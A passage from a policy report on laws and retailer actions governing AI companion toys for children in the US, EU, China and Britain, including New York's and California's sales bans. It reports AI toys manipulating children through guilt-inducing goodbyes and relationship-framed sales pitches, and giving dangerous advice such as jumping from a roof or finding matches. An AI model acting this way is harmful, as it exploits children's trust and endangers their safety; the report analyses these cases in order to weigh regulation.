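No general American rule fills the gap, partly because of a fight that began in 1978, when the FTC proposed banning television advertising to children too young to understand it. Broadcasters, toy companies and cereal makers objected. In 1980, Congress stopped the effort and barred the agency from using unfairness as the basis for similar industry-wide rules on children's advertising. The FTC can still act against an individual company for deceptive or unfair practices, and could argue that a toy deceives a child when it presents a sales pitch as friendly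 advice. In a nonbinding 2023 paper, FTC staff advised companies not to blur advertising and entertainment for children at all.

The Children's Advertising Review Unit, the industry's own watchdog, has guidelines against host selling, and in 2024 it warned companies that its guidelines apply to AI. It can publicize a violation or refer it to the FTC, but it can't fine anyone.

SB 1119 covers what a toy says if the toy counts as a companion chatbot. A California company may not use what a child confides in a chat to target advertising at her. It may still base advertisements on her age, general location or a product interest she expresses during the session, as long as it clearly labels them. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship." Lawmakers seem to have had in mind cases like a toy bear telling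 a child it could come to the park if she had the travel pack.

Ads are harder to label in speech than on a screen. A toy could say "This is an ad" before its pitch, but a four-year-old may not know what an ad is, and her parents may be in another room. For the youngest children, it would be simpler to keep sales messages out of the toy and send them to the parents.

European consumer law forbids telling children directly to buy an advertised product or to persuade their parents to buy it, and Britain has kept this ban. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ban to an online game that encouraged players, in language aimed at children, to buy equipment for their characters. By the same reasoning, a toy that says "Ask your dad to get Disney Stories" would probably break the law in Germany. A toy that says "I know a great Disney story" might not, because it doesn't tell the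 child to buy or ask for anything.

### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, but only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend this. It has been in effect since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

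The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt ever riskier challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, in return for digital rewards. Miko 3's suggestion that a tester could jump from a roof is similar, though it was one bad reply rather than a system of rewards. A bear's "I'll miss you" would hardly fall under the ban, because a few extra minutes of play aren't a significant harm. The ban therefore covers the worst toys, while New York's law also covers ordinary toys that say things like this. Since August 2026, companies in the EU have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to take children's limited understanding into account.

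The new EU Toy Safety Regulation, which lawmakers adopted in November 2025, is more relevant to the dispute over companionship. It will require manufacturers of digital toys to assess risks to children's mental health as well as choking, chemical and fire hazards. This could cover toys that make children feel guilty for leaving, if regulators can agree on how to measure that effect. The regulation does not apply until August 2030.

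China's rules deal most directly with the relationship between users and chatbots. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, companies could not design these services to replace human companionship or create dependence, and had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The final measures, which took effect in July 2026, bar companies from offering minors virtual relatives or romantic partners, and require a guardian's consent before children under 14 use other services of this kind.

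China's rules apparently still let a parent allow a plush rabbit that calls itself a friend, since it is neither a relative nor a partner. The rules are stricter than California's on some relationships but leave more to parents than New York's. They could also influence toys abroad, because Chinese factories make many of the AI toys sold elsewhere, though a company can ship different software for export.

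Britain has no comparable law on chatbots that claim to be friends or to have feelings, but its children's design code is unusually specific about connected toys. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has applied the code since 2020 and gave companies until September 2021 to comply. The code covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. Companies should put the child's best interests first, collect as little data as possible, set privacy to "high" by default and avoid design tricks that nudge children into giving up more data.

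Under the code, makers of connected toys should explain before purchase how they use data, and plan for several people using one toy. They should also avoid recording secretly, for example by adding a light that shows when the toy is listening. Courts and the regulator must take the code into account when they apply data protection law, though breaking the code isn't an offense in itself. The regulator put the code under review after Parliament changed data protection law in 2025. The code limits how toys may persuade children to give up their data, but does little about toys that keep children talking for other reasons.

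### The case for regulating features

Supporters of feature rules want to remove the parts of a product that may harm children but keep the rest. The evidence on learning fits this idea reasonably well. A character can help a child understand a story by asking her questions about it, without claiming to love her, so the rules could ban emotional pleas and still allow these questions. The rules also let adults use AI companions once they prove their age.

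Researchers have tested few of the forbidden features separately, and hardly any with young children, which weakens the case for banning them. Experiments show that clingy goodbyes keep adults talking longer, but no comparable evidence shows that children benefit when an AI toy can't remember details such as a dog's name from one day to the next. Supporters can answer that lawmakers don't need a trial to stop a company from telling a child something false, and that replacing a clingy goodbye with "Bye! Have fun at the park" sacrifices almost nothing. This argument is convincing for bans on chatbots claiming to have feelings, but much less so for limits on memory, which can make a tutor better.

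The Business Council predicts that children will lose access to useful tools, and that students who can't afford private tutors will lose the most. New York's law neither bans nor exempts AI tutors. Its exemption for research and technical assistance covers only systems that can't discuss anything else. A tutor may be able to use a child's spelling mistakes from last week if a court decides that they aren't "matters personal to the user." To avoid that uncertainty, a company could exclude everyone under 18, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat. Some children would then go without an AI tutor, and others would look for a service that checks ages less carefully.

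Age checks burden adults too. A company in New York must check adults' ages before offering them a chatbot with any of the forbidden features, and it can't just take their word. It must offer at least one method that either doesn't rely on a government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the information immediately after the check. These rules offer some protection, but the deletion requirement helps only if companies obey it, and leaks of toy data show that some companies are careless.

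This objection is strong for general assistants but weak for toys. A company that sells a bear for three-year-olds knows who will use it, so it can apply the children's rules to every user without checking ages, which California's law explicitly allows. Adults who want the bear to say it's lonely couldn't have that, but the loss seems small.

A free-speech challenge is the most serious legal threat to these laws. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that the games were protected speech and that children have a right to receive it. A company could argue that New York is similarly restricting what the company's characters may say. New York could reply that it is regulating a product's design, and that the state may stop a business from deceiving children. In 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida made a preliminary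 decision not to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide.

Courts are also divided on related laws for social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, report that in June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's social media restrictions on minors. Masnick calls the decision a product of moral panic. He thinks it follows partly from a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that allowed age checks on pornography sites.

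In November 2026, the technology trade group NetChoice sued to block New York's law on addictive social media feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). It also sued over the state's required warnings on social media, which Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes as forcing websites to speak for the government. Neither suit concerns the chatbot law, but a similar argument could be made against compulsory "I am an AI" notices. NetChoice is already fighting an Arkansas law on harmful design features (MediaPost, 2026, *NetChoice To Court*).

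Rules against factual falsehoods, such as a toy's claim to be alive, are probably the most likely to survive a court challenge. Courts give false commercial claims little protection. A ban on a chatbot's opinions is much harder to defend, because it applies whether or not those opinions mislead anyone.

Even a valid law can be hard to enforce. An attorney general can sue OpenAI or Mattel, which have offices, lawyers and money, but many AI toys come from small overseas companies that sell through online marketplaces and can start again under another name. Apitor could not pay its fine. A seller with no American office may never answer a lawsuit, though the shops that stock its toys are much easier to find.

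## Sales bans and retailer removals

New York and California have each passed a fixed-term ban on toys that contain a companion chatbot. Neither starts in time for the 2026 holiday season. Amazon acted sooner and removed most children's AI toys from its store in early December.

### New York's five-year ban

Governor Hochul signed New York's chatbot toy ban on 24 November 2026. It takes effect on 22 February 2027 and expires five years later. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that it covers both online and physical shops. *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the final text, forbids anyone to manufacture, exchange, hold for sale, distribute or sell a "chatbot toy" in the state. It doesn't forbid owning a toy, playing with it or running its servers, so a child who gets one this Christmas can legally keep using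 it. Germany was stricter in 2017, when it banned the talking doll Cayla and told parents to destroy it.

The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that a toy hurt anyone. A 30-day violation could cost $450,000. The law doesn't specify whether ten toy bears on a shelf count as one violation or ten.

The ban applies to everyone, but it may not be enforceable against shops. The attorney general can sue only an "operator," meaning a business that operates or provides an AI companion in a toy. A toy maker that runs the chatbot is clearly an operator, but a shop could argue that it only sells the toy. The law lists operators and sellers separately elsewhere, which supports this argument. A court might still decide that selling the toy counts as providing the companion, and large retailers probably won't want to take that risk.

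The law also doesn't require a study of the toys, although its sponsor has described it as if it did. The New York State Senate's first version of the bill, from March, gave four state officials four years to report on the toys' risks and benefits, including whether the toys teach anything, whether they replace human company, how they affect children at different ages, and whether parents use the controls. Lawmakers then deleted this requirement. FastDemocracy's *A 11144* (2026) records that the Assembly replaced its own bill with the amended text on 2 June. In a press release the same day, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), the sponsor still promised that an interagency task force would study the toys during the ban. State agencies could choose to study them anyway, or lawmakers could amend the law to require it.

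### Which talking bears are illegal?

New York's law defines a chatbot toy as a toy for children aged 12 or under with an "AI companion" built into or integrated with it. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) illustrates the definition with two bears that give the same answer about dinosaurs. One recites a recorded fact, while the other remembers what the child was worried about and brings it up the next day.

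| What the law looks for | Reciting bear | Remembering bear |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps information from earlier conversations to personalize new ones | No | Yes, it remembers that she is afraid of swimming |
| Asks unprompted questions about feelings | No | Yes, "Are you still scared of swimming?" |
| Keeps up a dialogue about personal matters | No | Yes, from one day to the next |
| Covered by the ban? | No | Yes |

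A shopper who tried both bears for half a minute might not notice any difference. An investigator would need to talk to the bears over several days or get the maker's design documents.

A toy counts as an AI companion only if it has all three features, because the definition joins them with "and." Suppose a toy bear runs on a language model and will discuss anything, but it keeps no memory of the child from one day to the next and never asks how she feels. Read literally, the ban doesn't cover it, even if it tells her where to find matches. Much of the evidence lawmakers cited for the ban consists of replies like that, which require no memory.

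The ban also overlaps with the law on chatbot features that Hochul signed in October. From 1 January 2027, that law bars chatbots from asking minors unprompted questions about their emotions. A toy that obeys it lacks one of the three features and so seems to fall outside the sales ban. If courts read the definition this way, the ban will mainly give the attorney general a second way to stop toys that already break the October law. That could still be useful, because she could act on a toy's design instead of catching each forbidden reply.

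### California's four-year ban

California's ban, SB 867, became law on 10 September 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), no one may make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, hold one for sale, or offer one to a retailer. The ban covers physical products that companies design, market or manufacture for play by children under 16, and it expires on 1 January 2031. The text gives no start date. California laws ordinarily take effect on the following 1 January, which matches the 1 January 2027 date in The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

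The bill's first draft covered toys for children aged 12 or under (California State Senate, 2025). By June 2026 the bill covered toys for everyone under 18, and lawmakers then settled on an age limit of 16. They also added the word "physical," which excludes apps and purely online tutoring programs.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 22 February 2027 to February 2032 | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 |
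| Toys covered | For children aged 12 or under | For children under 16 |
| Kind of chatbot | Has all three features in the definition | Can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations |
| Reciting bear | Legal | Legal |
| Forgetful chatbot bear | Probably legal | Unclear |
| Remembering bear | Banned | Banned |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | People who suffer an injury |
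| Study ordered | None | None |

California's definition, unlike New York's, covers chatbots that don't ask about feelings, so a toy bear that remembers a child and chats warmly with her could be illegal in California but legal in New York.

In California, violators of SB 867 face the same lawsuits as companion chatbot companies. An injured person could recover the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to a June analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). The California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to make shops liable only if they knew that a toy broke the law. The final text contains no such protection, so a shop that doesn't know how a toy works has good reason not to stock it.

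### Proposals elsewhere

Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys died and that a member of Congress has introduced a federal bill. A Pennsylvania House bill proposed a three-year moratorium, according to Giella.

A federal law could also weaken the state bans. In March 2026, the White House published a list of AI priorities for Congress that included protecting minors and avoiding a patchwork of state rules. According to The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026), these priorities would still let states address "local concerns." Whether the bans would count as local concerns would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

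### From the coalition letter to Amazon's removals

PIRG published its 2026 toy tests on 17 November. On 23 November, the coalition that had counted AI toy listings on Amazon, made up of more than 150 child safety groups and experts, sent an open letter to the heads of Amazon and eBay. The coalition wanted both companies to stop selling AI toys until the toys were proven safe for children. Verghese (2026) announced the letter for Fairplay, one of the organizers, in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*.

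Retailers began by removing individual products. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) reported on 25 November that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had moved to pull two of the toys that testers had criticized. The site is a small blog, so its account should be treated cautiously. But *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) confirms that Amazon removed a plush bunny tested by PIRG, and later removed toys tested by NBC News and Common Sense Media.

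By 2 December, Amazon was removing AI toys made by any brand it had not approved. To get approval, a brand must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, obtain parents' consent where the law requires it, and let parents control their child's activity and data. Giella lists Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol among the brands whose toys disappeared. Fairplay's Rachel Franz welcomed the change but said a few toys had "slipped through the cracks" and that Amazon should explain how it will approve brands.

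Amazon's conditions cover content, privacy and parental control, but none clearly covers attachment. A robot that calls itself a child's best friend could meet all four, depending on what Amazon means by "suitable." Miko already has a children's privacy certificate and parental controls, and the company told Newsweek that PIRG had found its safety guardrails the most consistent. Miko could be back on Amazon fairly soon, at least outside the two states with bans. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon won't sell these toys in California once the ban begins there, which suggests it may sell approved ones elsewhere.

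AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale. It is reasonable to let adults buy them, but the exception also gives sellers an easy way to evade the rule. Some sellers had already entered an age of 16 to 18 on pages that promoted the toys for three-year-olds. They could delete the promotion and keep selling the same cuddly product. To prevent this, Amazon would have to judge products by their design and advertising as well as the age the seller enters.

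Other retailers have done less. Walmart told Newsweek it blocks AI and internet-connected toys for children unless they meet its certification requirements. Franz said eBay had not taken the same step as Amazon.

Amazon's decision affected the 2026 holiday season, which the laws could not do. But a company can reverse such a decision at any time, and it earns money from the products it judges. In Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026), consumer advocates argue that parents "cannot rely on corporations" to decide which toys are safe and want more states to pass bans.

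### The case for a moratorium

Supporters of a ban argue that companies should show that a toy is safe before selling it to three-year-olds, because otherwise families discover the problems at home. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote that children should not be "the testing ground for unregulated AI companionship products." Nobody has followed young children with AI toys long enough to learn how the toys affect their friendships. If the toys do lasting harm, the first evidence may come after hundreds of thousands of children have had them for years.

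Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to ban AI toys, since it applies to ordinary toys too. But supporters of a ban have a fairly good reason to treat AI toys differently, because they imitate relationships, and small children learn to deal with people through relationships. The maker can also change every toy's behavior at once with an update. The benefits are uncertain too, so a child probably loses little by waiting.

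Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored California's bill, argued that young children often believe conversational AI has human-like knowledge and authority, and may therefore follow its bad advice. A four-year-old can't check a chatbot's answer or cancel the subscription as an adult can, and her parents may not have heard the answer.

Some of the supporters' evidence concerns products other than toys. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026) begins with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after a long relationship with a chatbot. The committee's analysis also cites the cases of Adam Raine and a 17-year-old in Texas. All three teenagers used apps or general assistants, which the toy bans do not cover. Their cases show that a chatbot can fail a vulnerable young person terribly, but they reveal little about how an AI plush toy affects a five-year-old.

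Supporters also say that a temporary ban gives safety rules time to catch up with the technology. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's bill, calls it a "pause button." Lawmakers can write rules more easily before an industry has millions of customers and a large lobbying budget. A sales ban is also simpler to apply than rules about what a chatbot may say, because a shop can stop selling a product but can't supervise its conversations.

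The sponsors may want a permanent ban rather than a temporary pause. In March, Andrew Gounardes, who wrote New York's bill, said there was "no way in hell" that a teddy bear or Barbie doll should contain a chatbot (Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids' toys* (2026)). That opinion is defensible, but a study of how well the toys work would probably not change it.

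### The case against

The Toy Association, which represents American toy companies, opposes moratoriums and favors studying the toys and children's safety. It was writing voluntary guidelines for AI toys in March 2026 and was still working on them in November. Its members would lose sales under a ban. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but unpublished voluntary guidelines are a weak alternative to a law.

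Critics can also point out how few toys anyone has tested. PIRG tested seven in 2026, while the coalition found more than 50 on Amazon alone. Two of the seven did very badly, but PIRG did not choose its toys at random, so its results can't be used to estimate what share of all AI toys would fail. The products also change quickly. Giella reports that Miko 3 protested less when told goodbye than in earlier tests and that parents could now turn its chatbot off. A ban that lasts until 2032 could remain in force long after companies fix the faults that led to it. However, companies often fix these faults only after someone publishes them.

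The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that a ban treats careful and careless companies alike. It argues that manufacturers have no incentive to compete on safety if "no level of safety makes their product legal to sell." It would prefer safety standards, which California uses for other toy hazards. This is the critics' best argument, although it overstates the effect. A company can make its toy legal by removing the features that make it a companion, and it can still sell the original in 48 other states. But a toy that keeps those features stays illegal even if the company improves its filters.

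How much children would lose under the bans depends on which benefits require a companion. The experiments in which children learned from a talking character mostly used prepared questions about a story or a science program. A toy that did the same would probably remain legal in both states. The bans could prohibit a reading robot that remembers a child's interests and progress and is friendly enough to count as a companion. Such a robot might help some children, perhaps especially those who are shy with adults, but there is little evidence for this.

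Parents who want a banned toy can still get one. A family in New York City can buy it in New Jersey, or order it from an overseas website that the attorney general would have trouble punishing. A ban will work best on parents who would have bought an AI toy on impulse from a familiar shop. Those who go looking for one may buy from a less careful seller, and will still have no independent test to rely on.

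The bans also do not cover phone apps. A parent could open a general chatbot on a phone, put it behind an ordinary teddy bear and let a four-year-old talk to it. That chatbot may have weaker protections for small children than a good AI toy. Supporters of the bans can reply that both states regulate chatbots in apps through other laws, and that a toy reaches younger children and stays in the bedroom. The gap matters most if families replace banned toys with apps. Nobody has measured whether they will.

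### Would the bans prevent the research they are waiting for?

Neither law has an exemption for research. A psychologist in New York could still buy a toy in another state and watch children play with it in a laboratory, since the law there doesn't forbid owning or using one. But lending 200 toy bears with memory to families for a larger study could count as distributing them, and building one at a university could count as manufacturing. California's law doesn't list distribution among the forbidden acts, so lending toys there looks safer than building them.

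The attorney general is unlikely to sue a university over a toy bear, and could do so only if the university counted as an operator. But university lawyers tend to be cautious, and a researcher who needs approval for a study with four-year-olds won't want to explain that the toy is technically illegal. Lawmakers could fix this with a one-sentence exemption for studies that an ethics board has approved and parents have agreed to.

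The Reason Foundation warns that a freeze would limit what manufacturers can teach lawmakers. This isn't a serious problem while only two states have bans, because about five-sixths of Americans live elsewhere and toy makers will keep collecting data from them. It would become more serious if most large states also passed bans, because researchers would then depend on data from children in other countries or on prototypes nobody uses in ordinary life.

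The lack of funding and deadlines is a bigger obstacle. Researchers would have to follow children for several years to learn whether a toy changes how a child makes friends, so they would need to start almost immediately to have results before the bans expire. New York dropped the only study either law would have required, and neither law provides funding. If nobody does the research, supporters will be able to say in 2031 that the toys remain unproven, and critics will be able to blame the bans for that.

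Researchers could begin by comparing children who received AI toys before the bans started, and who can legally keep using them, with children whose parents wanted a toy but didn't buy one in time. The two groups would differ in other ways, so the comparison would be weaker than a randomized trial. The study would also have to start soon, before the children lose interest in the toys or the companies shut down the servers.
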